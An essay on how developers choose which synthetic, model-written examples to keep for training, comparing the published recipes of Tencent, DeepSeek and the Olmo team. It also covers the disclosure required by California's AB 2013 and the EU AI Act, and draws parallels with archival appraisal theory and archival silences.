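# Retention rules for synthetic training data and the values of later models

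## What do developers keep and discard, and what must they disclose?

Developers train language models partly on synthetic data, which means examples that a model wrote wholly or in part. They often generate more of it than they use. A retention rule is the procedure that decides which of these candidate outputs go on to training. Developers mostly write such rules to check correctness, quality or format, but a rule may also change the next model's values, the considerations it consistently favours when they conflict.

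*Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (July 2026) describes how Tencent's robotics researchers produced about one million training examples for a model that looks at camera images and reasons about what a robot should do. The generator, the model that writes candidate outputs, was a version of this model that they had already taught to reason at length. It wrote four candidates for each question in a large pool with known answers. The researchers then used a retention rule to discard some of them. This step is called rejection sampling. They then trained an earlier saved state of the model to imitate the remaining candidates, along with ordinary short answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning.

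Tencent's rule has three parts. The final answer must reach a minimum score against the reference answer. A language model acting as critic must find the written reasoning coherent, free of repetition and tied to what the image shows. The team also favoured questions on which the candidates agreed, taking agreement as a sign that the generator had reasoned its way to the answer rather than guessed it. These criteria mostly serve as quality control, but the preference for agreement also tilts the training set toward questions the generator already answers consistently.

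Tencent's team published its scoring formulas but not the minimum scores, so readers can't tell how strict the rule was. For a task such as pointing at the handle of a cup, a candidate earns 1 − *d*/200, where *d* is the distance between its point and the correct one, and anything more than 200 units away earns zero. A minimum score of 0.5 would accept every point within 100 units of the target, while a minimum of 0.9 would accept only points within 20 units, a circle with one twenty-fifth of the area. The team left this minimum as a Greek letter. The omission hardly matters for multiple-choice questions, where a candidate scores either 0 or 1. The missing instructions to the critic matter more, because "coherent" can mean many things. Readers also can't work out what share of candidates was rejected. With four candidates per question, a million survivors imply at least 250,000 questions,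 but the true number could be far higher.

### Correctness tests

The most widely copied rule of this sort comes from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes DeepSeek's R1 as the clearest documented recipe for a reasoning model and notes that Alibaba's larger Qwen 3 models and Xiaomi's MiMo mirrored it. Other developers may therefore have adopted DeepSeek's choice about what to keep.

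*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the company sampled several answers to each reasoning prompt and kept only the correct ones. With some general material added, the final set held 804,745 examples. Mathematics supplied 395,285 of them and code 211,129, so about three quarters of the training examples at this stage came from two subjects in which a machine can often check the answer. Other science supplied 10,124 and logic puzzles 10,395. DeepSeek presumably wanted a model that was good at mathematics and code, but keeping only correct answers also favours subjects where correctness can be tested, whatever else the developer wants.

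When no simple program could check an answer, DeepSeek used another of its models, DeepSeek-V3, to judge it against a reference answer, given the question. DeepSeek published an example of the instructions. They define a "correct" answer as one that agrees fully with the reference in both reasoning and conclusion, with no errors or omissions. An "incorrect" answer must contain major errors in key steps or in the conclusion, or completely miss the point of the question. An answer that reaches the right conclusion by a different valid route fits neither definition, and neither does one that skips a small step. DeepSeek-V3 must still classify these answers, but the instructions don't specify how.

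The Allen Institute for AI, a research institute that publishes its models together with their data and code, used correctness tests to select training data for *Olmo 3* (2025). For one set of programming problems, its team had QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen group, write up to 16 answers per prompt and kept those that passed a set of tests written by OpenAI's GPT-4.1. This method would also have discarded a correct program if it failed a badly written test.

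The same team's instruction-following data give an idea of how much such a rule can remove. The prompts contain requirements that a program can check, and the team kept only the answers that met them. One set shrank from 286,003 examples to 135,851, a loss of 52.5%. The removal rates that the team published for that set add up to less than 2%, and the column for domain checks has only a dash. Failed requirements probably explain the rest, but the reader has to infer this.

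Developers can also use correctness to choose which *questions* to keep. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to replicate R1, describes several sets of examples that R1 wrote, including one of 894,000 and one of 79,000 called Light-R1. In one phase, Light-R1's builders kept only questions that a smaller model failed often enough and that R1 answered correctly some of the time but not always. This rule is nearly the opposite of Tencent's preference for agreement. Both sets are described as "high-quality", which suggests that readers can learn little from the phrase about what a rule selects for.

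### Scores against a written standard

Many chatbot prompts have no reference answer, so developers use a judge, usually another model, to score candidate responses against written instructions.

The Olmo team built preference data, which consists of pairs of answers to the same prompt with one marked as better. For each prompt, they drew four answers from a pool of about twenty models from several developers, and GPT-4.1 scored them using the judge instructions from a public dataset called UltraFeedback. The team kept the best answer as the one to prefer and the worst as the one to avoid, and discarded the other two. They wanted a wide gap between best and worst, so they made exactly two of the four models small or old ones. A random draw would have included two or more weak models only about a third of the time. This is a sensible way to teach skill, but the pairs can also teach other traits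 that separate strong models from weak ones, such as tone or readiness to refuse. The team tried GPT-5 as the judge in early experiments but stayed with GPT-4.1 because it did better.

To make its web search data, the team used GPT-5 to rate each existing query on a five-point scale for how much it called for a long answer, how checkable the facts were and how much searching it needed. The team kept only queries rated 4 or 5. It then removed search sessions that broke the required format and, where it had a correct answer for comparison, those that ended in a wrong answer.

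Developers can also apply a written standard earlier, in the generator's instructions, so that the examples they retain already reflect it. For some of its roughly 200,000 general examples, DeepSeek asked DeepSeek-V3 to write out its thinking before answering. It told the model to keep paragraphs short, sound conversational, and avoid technical formatting. The principle it called most important was to begin from the user's whole situation, including unstated needs. Human annotators then checked the outputs for accuracy, which has little to do with that principle. DeepSeek classed the principle as a matter of style, but it is a view about what a good assistant pays attention to.

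Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes its standard, a long document it calls a constitution. When it released a new version in January 2026, it said that Claude uses the document to write several kinds of synthetic training data and to rank possible responses. Readers can therefore see what the ranking is meant to favour. The document does not include the ranking prompts or say how many responses were rejected.

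### Topics, keywords and borrowed identities

Developers also remove text because of its topic. The Olmo team sorted their examples by topic and removed or reduced those that didn't suit their model, such as requests for pictures and excess greetings. They tested the change with handwritten questions, in what they call a vibe test, and found that it "qualitatively improves model behavior". The evidence for this filter is therefore the team's expert impression, which may be good enough for filtering greetings.

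Other removals were more closely related to values. DeepSeek R1 had written the answers to Olmo 3's chat and safety prompts, and the team removed reasoning that reflected "Chinese political values". They also removed examples that mentioned other model developers or other models' training cutoff dates, since a model that imitates another model's text can come to describe itself as that model. Before training the larger of two versions, they filtered again for text that identified the model as a different one and for unsuitable prompts, which reduced the set from 2,268,468 examples to 2,253,916.

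No other rule in these recipes targets a political leaning so openly. The rule makes sense only if a model can pick up such a leaning by imitating text that developers kept for its reasoning or helpfulness. The report does not define the values in question, but it links to the filtering scripts, so readers could check how the team implemented the rule. That is more than Tencent or DeepSeek provide for their filters. Still, a list of search terms would leave unclear what the team meant to exclude and why it chose those terms.

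The borrowing involves more than one pair of models. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) says that an older model, DeepSeek-V2.5, wrote answers for creative writing, role-play and simple questions, and human annotators checked the answers for accuracy. DeepSeek reused part of the V3 training set for R1, which then wrote answers for Olmo 3. A habit of phrasing or judgement in DeepSeek-V2.5 would have been subject to several retention rules before reaching Olmo 3, most of which tested for other things.

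Topic and safety filters also remove far more from some datasets than from others. The Olmo team reports that each stage of filtering removed between 0 and 1% of most datasets, and that is about right for their mathematics and code. But a new batch from WildChat, a collection of people's conversations with chatbots, shrank from 74,997 examples to 36,417. The stage labelled domain filtering removed 48.09%, compared with 14.57% in an older batch from the same collection. For chat data, the team describes this stage as removing prompts and answers tagged as unsafe. It is hard to tell whether safety tags account for the whole 48%, because the topic filter was also applied to WildChat and has no column of its own in the table. Either way, the heaviest cut was to ordinary conversation, where a model can show more of its manner and values than in a proof.

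### Length, language and format

Rules about form are the easiest to write down, and developers publish them most precisely. The Olmo team removed any answer in which Chinese characters made up 5% or more of the text, to keep the model writing in English. They also searched for sentences or paragraphs that recurred ten times or more, and phrases that recurred fifty times or more, because reasoning models sometimes repeat themselves in loops even when they reach a correct answer. About 0.1% of QwQ-32B's responses had this repetition. The team also removed empty outputs and reasoning that stopped before reaching an answer.

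DeepSeek's rules on form are vaguer and probably had more effect. The team found the generator's reasoning "sometimes chaotic and difficult to read", so they filtered out reasoning that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code, without specifying what length counted as long. These filters applied regardless of whether the answer was right, so a correct solution could be discarded because its reasoning switched between Chinese and English. The resulting model learned to reason more legibly, but it also learned from the problems the generator happened to solve legibly, which may not resemble the rest.

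### Permission and ratings

The last kind of rule concerns consent to use the text. The Olmo team removed examples with non-commercial or unclear licences. They left out prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of shared ChatGPT conversations, because of its "questionable provenance". They also limited what they took from one large Nvidia collection to reasoning written by DeepSeek and Qwen models without any involvement from Llama models. These rules protect the owners of datasets and models, and benefit the people who typed the prompts only indirectly. Licensing decisions also determine which companies' models the new one will imitate.

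The Olmo, DeepSeek and Tencent teams list no filter that keeps an answer because a user liked it. Companies with large consumer products have many such ratings. According to Popular AI's summary in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026), OpenAI's disclosure under California law includes information from users and from human trainers among its broad sources of data. These categories are too broad to show whether OpenAI uses thumbs-up ratings in deciding what to keep.

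### How much of each recipe is public

| | *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* | *DeepSeek-R1* | *Olmo 3* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates per prompt | 4 | Several, no number | Up to 16 for one code set; 4 for judged pairs |
| Judge instructions | Criteria only | An example in full | Names a public set |
| Numerical thresholds | Symbols only | None | For language, repetition and search queries |
| Share removed | Not given | Not given | By dataset and stage |
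| Discarded candidates | Not described | Not described | The worst of four stays, as an answer to avoid |
| Examples kept for fine-tuning | About 1 million | 804,745 | 2,268,468 (smaller model) |

Olmo 3 discloses far more than other projects, yet even its figures don't quite add up. For Aya, a multilingual collection, the team lists a 5.62% loss to the Chinese-character filter, which would be more than 5,000 examples, but the final count is only 265 below the original. Perhaps they measured the filter's effect and chose not to apply it because the dataset was meant to cover several languages. That would be reasonable, but the table doesn't indicate it.

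The model that generated the answers DeepSeek sorted had itself been trained in an earlier round of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a study by outside researchers, says the data for that round "remains unknown". A retention rule can only choose among the candidates it receives, so even a full account of the rule would leave part of the selection unexplained.

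Discarded text is the scarcest material. Olmo 3's preference pairs preserve some of it because training needs bad examples to contrast with good ones. However, the pairs keep only the worst answers and omit those that narrowly lost, which would reveal more about where the judge drew the line.

### What California requires

Developers have published all of this by choice, but the law requires different disclosures. Under California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, developers of generative AI must post high-level summaries of their training data on their websites for any system available since January 2022, according to the law firm Goodwin (2026). The law exempts some security, aviation and defence systems, but not small companies or models with publicly downloadable weights.

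The summary must address 12 topics, two of which bear directly on synthetic data and filtering. A developer must state whether it used synthetic data in developing the system and, according to Popular AI's account of the statute, whether and why it cleaned or processed the data. Other topics include the sources and licences of the datasets, any personal information they contain, the dates of collection and the number of data points. Developers may give ranges or estimates for that number if a dataset keeps changing.

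A retention rule arguably falls under the cleaning topic, because sorting candidates is a way of processing data. But a developer only has to say whether and why it processed the data, so DeepSeek could comply with one sentence about removing wrong answers and unreadable reasoning. None of the 12 topics requires disclosure of a judge's instructions, a threshold or a rejection rate. The count of data points doesn't show how many candidates were rejected either, because it covers only the datasets that the developer used, which exclude rejected candidates. The Olmo team could describe its filter for political values as removal of unsuitable content, and that summary might well comply.

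The state's own defence of the law is hard to reconcile with this. California argues that the summaries help people compare systems and identify possible sources of bias or limitations. MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) reports that the state's attorney general told the court the facts in them will help consumers choose between models. For that purpose, the rule used to select a model's examples would seem at least as useful to know as the dates on which the developer collected them.

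xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, sued on 29 December 2025 to block even this modest disclosure requirement. It argued that the law compels speech and exposes trade secrets, and that even a partial account of its sources could give competitors useful information. In early March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law for xAI during the case. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reported that the judge found xAI had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard argument on 18 November, when one judge asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not ruled by 28 November, and the requirement remains in force.

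AB 2013 sets no penalty of its own. Enforcement would probably come through California's general law against unfair competition, and the state's justice department has asked for money to monitor compliance. In *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, the legal scholar Sokhansanj (2026) called the law modest on its face and noted that the state had yet to enforce it as of January 2026. A ruling for xAI on the constitutional questions would make retention rules harder to write, since the instructions given to a judge model are closer to trade secrets than a list of broad data sources is.

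### What the European Union requires

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and the European Commission issued the template for it in July 2025. In the section on synthetic data, a provider must state whether it created such data for training, or had someone else create it, and in what form, such as text or images. The provider must also identify the models that generated the data.

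That last requirement goes beyond anything in AB 2013. For a model built as Olmo 3 was, the summary would have to name QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, and a reader could then ask what those models tend to favour. The template is narrower on filtering. Providers must describe in general terms the measures they took to keep illegal content out of the training data, and explain how they respected copyright holders who had opted out. Neither heading covers filters for correctness, tone or political leaning.

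The Act has applied this duty to new models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026. Providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before the duty began. A provider can fully comply by naming its generator, without explaining how it selected from the generator's output.

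## What does archival appraisal theory say about choosing what to keep?

Disclosure laws don't specify how to choose what to keep, a question archivists have argued over for about a century. Archivists use the term "appraisal" for deciding which records have enough lasting value to keep. According to *Acquiring archives* (Millar, 2017), archivists of earlier centuries didn't consider keeping only some of what people offered them. Archivists can no longer keep everything, because modern government offices create tens of millions of case files a year.

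Six archivists' answers have shaped the debate. Each suggests a retention rule for synthetic data, though some of the parallels soon break down.

### Jenkinson: the creator chooses

Hilary Jenkinson, a British archivist, took the most restrictive position in *A Manual of Archive Administration* (1922), arguing that archivists should not select records at all. He thought the office that created the records should decide what to destroy, based on its own practical business needs. He regarded records as impartial evidence because officials wrote them to get work done, not to inform historians, and he thought an archivist who chose among them would add a later person's interests. For the same reason, he accepted that an office could destroy its records only while it did not see itself as producing historical evidence.

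An office may want to destroy evidence of its own misconduct. In 1945 and 1946 the US National Archives approved FBI requests to dispose of files, relying on the FBI's own descriptions of their contents. Its archivists reviewed those decisions only in 1978, under public pressure. In 1979 historians, journalists and campaign groups sued to stop the destruction.

Jenkinson's retention rule would keep whatever text a model produced in its ordinary work, without anyone scoring it for training. Logs of real use come close to this, such as WildChat, the collection of chatbot conversations that the Olmo team drew on, because people began those conversations for their own purposes. Rejection sampling doesn't fit, because the generator writes its candidates so that a developer can train on some of them. Tencent gives the generator part of the choice by preferring questions on which the candidates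 agreed, but this wouldn't satisfy Jenkinson's rule either. He trusted records because they were by-products of other business, and the candidates are written for training.

### Schellenberg: evidence and information

Theodore Schellenberg worked at the US National Archives, which had far too many records to let their creators choose what to keep. Schellenberg (1956) proposed in *The Appraisal of Modern Public Records* that archivists select records by two kinds of value. A record has evidential value if it shows how an agency was organised and functioned. It has informational value if it contains information about the people, events and problems the agency dealt with. He argued that accountability justified keeping evidential records even if no one could foresee a use for them. He also observed that archives keep most modern records for their information. For these records, he asked whether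 the information existed anywhere else, how concentrated and readable it was, and how much it mattered.

Schellenberg conceded that appraisal standards "can never be made precise". A more serious difficulty is that archivists have to guess what future researchers will find important. Soon after he wrote, historians began to turn from great men and events to groups of ordinary people, including women, Black Americans and workers. Much of the evidence about these groups was in routine files, which an archivist guided by the older kind of history had little reason to value.

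Informational value translates easily into a rule to keep outputs that are correct, readable and not duplicates. DeepSeek's tests for correctness and legibility already apply much of this rule. Evidential value would favour outputs that show how the generator behaves, including its typical mistakes. The parallel between archives and training data fails here because a model trained to imitate a mistake may repeat it, whereas a historian can read a record of misconduct without learning to commit it. A developer who wants that evidence would have to store it outside the training set, in a log containing a sample of rejected outputs and the reason for each rejection.

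### Booms: the values of the society that made the records

Hans Booms, a West German archivist, doubted that either the records or the archivist's expertise could settle what was valuable. In *Society and the Formation of a Documentary Heritage*, which appeared in English in 1987, he argued that archivists should find out what the society that produced the records considered important at the time and draw up a plan for documenting it. Booms thought this would give appraisal a public legitimacy that archivists' own judgement lacked.

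Public opinion survives mainly where somebody published it, which can skew a selection based on it. Andrew Henderson describes a small test of this at a Massachusetts court archive in *The Court as Archive* (2019), edited by Genovese, Luker and Rubenstein. In the late 1970s, a committee supervising the disposal of old court files worried about losing cases of unusual interest, so its researchers traced the cases reported on the front pages of the *Boston Globe* in 1933. The newspaper had concentrated on crime, while the court's work was overwhelmingly civil, so keeping the cases that contemporaries noticed would have left a misleading picture of the court.

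The retention rule closest to Booms's criterion keeps answers that users rate highly, or that respondents in a representative public survey would endorse. The survey is closer, since only some users rate answers. But Booms wanted a past society's values to decide what was kept in the record of that society, whereas a developer would use today's opinions to shape later answers for other people. It's also unclear which society should count. Taken literally, his criterion would mean judging DeepSeek R1's text by the values of the society in which DeepSeek built the model. By contrast, the Olmo team removed reasoning because it reflected "Chinese political values".

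### Samuels: a plan across institutions

The American archivist Helen Willa Samuels noticed that the usual practice was circular, because archivists kept what researchers asked for, and researchers asked for the kinds of things that archives already held. In *Who Controls the Past* (1986) and later work, she proposed instead that records creators, archivists and users first agree on an issue, activity or region that needed documenting, and then look for the records wherever they were. This made sense because no single institution holds the full record of, say, a modern scientific project.

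Such a plan is expensive and depends on institutions that may not want to cooperate. The planners also have to choose which topics to cover, so they judge the value of topics instead of documents.

The equivalent for a developer is a coverage plan, a list of situations the training data should contain, written before anyone looks at what the generators write well. It would help with a similar circularity in model development, where developers keep the data that raise scores on existing tests and then use the same tests to decide that the data are good. A coverage plan is also easier to carry out than Samuels's original, because a developer can order new text to fill a gap. But if the plan includes conversations with farm labourers and none exist, the generator will invent some, and the plan will look complete even though the new examples contain the generator's idea of farm labourers.

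### Cook: functions before documents

Terry Cook, a Canadian archivist, thought appraisal should start with institutions and what they do and reach individual documents last, the reverse of his colleagues' order. He called this approach macroappraisal. In *Many are called, but few are chosen*, Cook (1991) has the archivist rank institutions by criteria such as budget, place in the hierarchy and influence on society. Within each institution, the archivist reviews policy files first, then operational files, and case files about individual citizens last. By then, summaries or databases may already contain whatever is valuable in the case files, and the archivist can discard most series.

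In Cook's theory, a record's value comes from the interaction between an institution's structure, its functions and the citizens who deal with it. The record of a disputed pension claim can therefore be more worth keeping than that of a routine one, because it shows a citizen challenging what the agency intended.

Critics reply that analysing functions misses people's private character, which survives in personal papers. The ranking criteria also favour large and powerful institutions. Cook knew that marginalised people often enter the record only through their dealings with such institutions, and he urged archivists to look for them there. But this can't recover people who had no such dealings.

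A developer following Cook would list what people will rely on the model to do and ask who could be harmed if it did those things badly. It would then assign each function a share of the training set before testing individual candidates. DeepSeek's set for R1 was about three quarters mathematics and code. Under this rule, the company would have to justify that share by how much those subjects matter to people, not just by how easily the answers can be checked.

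I'd be hard to find a better match among the six theories, because developers can decide on shares before they generate anything.

Appraising training data differs from appraising government records because training partly determines what a model can do, whereas the law sets a department's functions before an archivist assesses its records. If a developer gives medical questions a small share of the retained data because few users ask them, the model may answer them badly, and even fewer users will ask.

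### Caswell: whose standpoint?

Michelle Caswell, an American scholar of archives, asks who decides which records have value. Caswell, Punzalan and Sangwand (2017) write in *Critical Archival Studies* that "there is no neutral in archives" and that standard appraisal undervalues records created by people of colour while claiming to be neutral. Caswell later proposed "feminist standpoint appraisal", in which archivists should assign value from the position of people whom existing arrangements oppress, and should be open about the position from which they judge. Part of the reasoning is that people subject to an institution often notice things its officials miss.

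But oppressed groups disagree among themselves, so somebody has to decide which group's view applies to a given record. An archivist from outside the group may also get its view wrong. Victims of police violence have good reason to value police files, so the worry that this approach would throw out the records of the powerful seems weaker.

Under the corresponding retention rule, the people affected by a kind of answer would judge the candidate answers, and the developer would publish who the judges were. Benefit claimants, for example, could score answers about disability benefits. This could work wherever developers already use judges, though it would add little when checking arithmetic. Telling a judge model to respond as a claimant would be a poor substitute, because the scores would reflect the model's picture of claimants.

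### The fat-file method

Archivists cannot read millions of files to apply these theories. One shortcut is the fat-file method, in which they keep the thick files on the assumption that contentious and complicated cases generate more paper.

The idea probably began in Massachusetts. By the mid-1970s the state's courts had about 2.7 million files in attics, basements and disused cells. A committee decided to keep everything from before 1859, which took up only an eighth of the space, and commissioned Michael Hindus, Theodore Hammett and Barbara Hobson to find a way to thin out the rest. They published their study in 1979.

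The researchers drew random files from one urban and one rural county. Their codebook, Hindus, Hammett and Hobson (1980), *Massachusetts Superior Court Files, 1859-1959*, covers 1,968 civil and 1,422 criminal cases. Nine scholars from law, history, statistics and other fields chose up to 82 variables to record about each file, including its size and a rating of its historical interest. Henderson reports that only 6.8% of the civil files and 8.1% of the criminal files had any historical interest, and most of those were rated low. Only three features consistently predicted interest: the file's thickness, whether the case was appealed and, for civil cases, whether it was in equity, a branch of law concerned with remedies such as injunctions. The researchers recommended keeping all files over two inches thick, all appealed cases and a random sample of the rest.

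Part of the link between a file's thickness and its interest came from how the researchers defined interest. Hindus and colleagues counted a file as interesting if, among other reasons, it contained "extraordinary documentation", such as the testimony of a woman who moved to the city and unknowingly ended up in a brothel. Long testimony makes a file thicker, so thickness was bound to predict this kind of interest to some extent.

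Archivists at the US National Archives later tested the method on litigation files from the Department of Justice. They rated thick files, thin files and a random sample of all files for archival value. Cook gives the results as percentages:

| | High | Medium | Low | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 0.2 | 0.2 | 15.2 | 82.2 |
| Thin files | 0.0 | 1.4 | 14.3 | 84.1 |
| Thick files | 5.1 | 19.3 | 36.2 | 39.2 |

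Cook calls this "a conclusive demonstration" that the method isolates the most important files. The figures support that for files of high value but are less encouraging for the rest. The top row adds up to 97.8% and the others to 99.8%, so the 0.2 for medium value in the top row is probably a misprint for 2.2. With that correction, the rows are consistent if about 4% of all files were thick. Keeping only the thick files would have saved nearly every file of high value but lost roughly six in ten of medium value, because thin files were so much more common.

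Thickness can also mislead. Cook gives the example of a loan repaid monthly over thirty years, which produces a file of 360 receipts. He therefore tells archivists to find out why the files in each series are thick before relying on the method. The Society of American Archivists' dictionary entry for *fat file* quotes a 1987 description of such files as "often fat with trivia".

Massachusetts itself seems to have moved away from the test. *Supreme Judicial Court Rule 1:11*, as amended from July 2026, requires courts to keep cases that the Supreme Judicial Court decided, and many other classes of record, but has no rule about thickness. The court's 2022 order on sampling has none either. It selects files by the last digits of their docket numbers and takes a larger share of older equity cases in three counties. Appeals and equity therefore still have some influence on what is kept. But the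 Massachusetts Trial Court's *Record retention introduction* still defines an "oversample" of thick files, "presumed important due to their large volume", so practice may lag behind the rule, or the glossary may be out of date.

Judges that favour long answers rely on much the same shortcut. People and judge models often prefer the longer of two answers, and length does sometimes reflect extra work or useful detail. Instructions that ask a judge to reward thoroughness create part of the link between length and preference, much as the definition of interest did in Massachusetts. The Olmo team found a case similar to the 360 receipts, in which a few of QwQ-32B's responses were long because the model had fallen into a loop.

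The judges' preference for length is harder to justify than the Massachusetts researchers' preference for thick files, for two reasons. First, lawyers in 1890 did not pad their files to get them archived, so thickness remained a fairly reliable sign of a contested case. But if a developer keeps longer answers and trains on them, the next generator will probably write longer answers whether or not they contain more. Second, the Massachusetts researchers read a random sample before adopting their rule, and recommended keeping a random sample alongside the thick files. A developer could similarly have people rate a random set of candidates for each kind of prompt and check whether length predicts quality for that kind. DeepSeek, Tencent and the Olmo team do not describe any such sample.

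### Can selection be neutral?

Caswell's claim that there is no neutral ground has an argument behind it, which goes roughly like this:

1. An archive or developer can't use everything, so it must leave something out.
2. Any method of leaving things out favours some features of the material over others.
3. The material doesn't determine which features deserve favour, so somebody's purposes must.
4. Those purposes serve some people better than others.

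It follows that no selection is neutral.

Few archivists would dispute that some records must be discarded. For Cook, the central dilemma is that archives can't keep everything of value. He adds that they shouldn't keep every record even if they could, because useless records obscure the rest. Developers are less limited by storage, but they have their own reason to be selective, because a model trained on wrong answers learns to give them.

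Random sampling is the best challenge to the idea that every method favours something, because no archivist's taste decides which files survive. Archivists adopted it partly to answer complaints that their appraisals weren't objective, according to a technical leaflet from MARAC, an association of archivists in the mid-Atlantic United States. Quebec used it for court files from 1920 onwards. Kolish (1994), in *Sampling Methodology and its Application*, argues that a statistical sample faithfully represents the courts' work, whereas picking interesting cases would emphasise "the caviar and champagne at the expense of the bread-and-butter".

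A random sample reproduces whatever imbalance the full set had, and it will probably miss rare cases. Cook suggests an extra sample of Aboriginal participants in a national investment programme, because a single sample might include very few of them. That choice depends on whether the archivist wants a proportional picture or enough cases to study a small group. Archivists who sample at random therefore still use judgement in designing the sample, even though they don't choose each file. Quebec, for example, kept every appealed case and everything from before 1920.

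Correctness tests are also a partial counterexample to the claim that purposes must decide what to keep. A program that checks whether 7 × 8 is 56 gives the same result whatever its user's purposes or politics. Choosing a criterion does depend on purposes, as in the decision to train heavily on problems with checkable answers, but applying one often doesn't.

The last premise is true of most selections but is little help in judging how much they matter. For example, a rule that removes empty outputs serves the developer's purposes but seems to treat no one unfairly.

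The argument therefore refutes a claim of complete neutrality, but it doesn't show that all criteria are equally value-laden, and they plainly aren't. Millar describes some approaches to appraisal as "highly objective" and others as "exceedingly subjective". One way to tell them apart is to ask whether people with different values would agree on which items pass. They would agree on whether an arithmetic answer is correct or a file is over two inches thick. They would agree less on whether reasoning is coherent, and probably much less on whether it reflects Chinese political values. Even the scholars in Massachusetts accepted that a different group might have chosen other signs of historical interest.

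A rule that everyone applies in the same way can still have uneven effects. In the 1980s the National Archives of Canada selected some case files by keeping those of people whose surnames began with F. Researchers had studied Canadian surnames and concluded that this would give a representative 3.54% of the population. Any two clerks would have selected the same files. But the rule rarely picked up East Indian or ethnic Chinese names, and it could never select a Korean one, because Korean surnames don't begin with F. The archive had dropped the method by 1991. The Olmo team's 5% limit on Chinese characters is just as easy to apply, but in a multilingual collection it would mainly exclude text by people writing in Chinese.

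## What is an archival silence, and does training data have them?

Archivists use the term "archival silence" for an absence or distortion in the surviving record, whether or not anyone intended it. For example, Canada's surname rule could never save the file of anyone with a Korean surname. The idea owes much to the Haitian anthropologist Michel-Rolph Trouillot, who wanted to explain how historians outside Haiti had neglected the Haitian Revolution.

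In August 1791 enslaved people in the north of Saint-Domingue, then France's most valuable colony, rose against the planters. By January 1804 they had ended slavery there, defeated an army sent by Napoleon and founded Haiti. France lost more men in the colony than at Waterloo. Yet before the 1970s few major American writers gave the revolution any importance, and very few American textbooks mentioned it.

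### Trouillot's four moments

In *Silencing the Past*, Trouillot (1995) argues that silences enter history at four moments: when people make sources, when they assemble sources into archives, when historians retrieve facts to build narratives, and when people decide afterwards what was significant.

The sources for the Haitian Revolution were lopsided from the start. Most of the enslaved couldn't write, and the planters who could had reasons not to describe organised resistance. In their papers, planters explained each escape separately: one man had run away because his master mistreated him, another because he was hungry. *An Unthinkable History*, Trouillot's chapter on the revolution, quotes a colonist who assured his wife in 1790 that a revolt was impossible. When news of the uprising reached Paris, Jean-Pierre Brissot, a moderate critic of colonialism, told the French assembly that it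 had to be false. He argued that fifty thousand slaves could not have gathered so fast, that they would not have thought of rebelling by themselves, and that French troops would have beaten them anyway.

Trouillot concludes that the revolution was "unthinkable even as it happened". His own evidence suggests this is slightly too strong. Some of the planters' representatives took the news seriously at once, and a deputy named Blangilly suggested that slaves might naturally want freedom. The idea was rare, though, and had little influence.

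The archives were less of an obstacle. French officials left plenty of records about the colony, although Haitian scholars had poorer access to archives than foreign scholars did. Most French historians ignored the records they had. For example, in an early negotiation the rebel leaders asked for three days a week to work their own gardens and an end to the whip. Trouillot says that most historians of the revolution know about these demands but don't discuss them, while many search hard for royalists or other outsiders who might have incited the slaves to revolt.

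Historians' judgements of significance account for the rest of the silence. Eric Hobsbawm's well-known history of the age of revolutions scarcely mentions Haiti, and a Penguin dictionary of modern history has no entry for it. Trouillot blames the profession's power to define "a serious object of research" rather than political bias, since Hobsbawm and the dictionary's editors probably had quite different politics. That definition can change. In the 1960s a new edition of C. L. R. James's *The Black Jacobins* and the American civil rights movement encouraged a rival account, which drew on histories that Haitians had been writing since the nineteenth century.

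Trouillot offers the four moments as tools for analysis and says they overlap in practice. Distinguishing them is useful because silences with different causes need different remedies. For example, finding more documents does little good if historians are ignoring the ones they already have.

### Exclusion, refusal and destruction

Carter's *Of Things Said and Unsaid* (2006) attributes many silences to power. Governments, wealthy people and educated elites create most of the records that archives keep, and they can sometimes stop others from speaking at all. Exclusion is less obvious when people do speak but archivists don't recognise what they said as a record. Archives built around written documents have often treated the oral traditions of Indigenous peoples in North America this way. A group without records finds it harder to tell its own history or seek redress for a wrong.

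Carter distinguishes this from silence that people choose. A group may keep its papers out of a state archive because it distrusts the state, or because its members want to keep telling their stories themselves. Some groups start their own archives, as Canadian feminists and gay and lesbian activists did. He counts this refusal as resistance even if nobody in power notices it, and asks archivists to respect it. He doesn't extend that respect to powerful people who leave gaps in the record to hide wrongdoing.

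These two pieces of advice are hard to follow together because an archivist may mistake a refusal for exclusion and fill the gap in good faith. Carter accepts that archivists will often struggle to tell refusal from exclusion. He also warns that an archivist who creates records, such as oral history interviews, on a group's behalf may distort what the group wanted to say.

Other gaps come from destruction or concealment rather than exclusion or refusal. In *Archival Silences* (2021), a collection covering a dozen countries, Moss and Thomas question whether "silence" is too benign a word for these. Cases in the book support their doubt. Malawi lost most of its government records from 1891 to 1919 in a fire. British officials later burned sensitive local files there and shipped others to Britain at independence. A researcher in Malawi today would find records missing in each case, but only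 the later losses came from officials' decisions. Britain's Foreign Office also denied for years that it held records from colonial Kenya, until a lawsuit by Kenyans forced it to admit that it did.

People usually discover a gap before they know its cause, and at that stage a vague word like "silence" is fair. Once the cause is known, a plainer word such as "burned", "withheld" or "never written" is better. The same goes for training data. The Olmo team removed reasoning that reflected "Chinese political values" and said so, so calling this a silence would make it sound more mysterious than it was.

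### The four moments in training

Each of Trouillot's moments has a rough equivalent in the making of a model. The first is what the generator can write. If a kind of answer turns up in a proportion *p* of its attempts, the chance that *k* independent candidates include at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. If an answer appears in 1% of attempts, four candidates per question, the number Tencent used, will include it for about 4% of questions. Sixteen, the most that the Olmo team drew for one set of programming problems, will include it for about 15%. For the other questions, the developer has no such answer to keep under any retention rule. Similarly, few people in the French assembly thought of a slave revolution, and most discussions went on without the idea.

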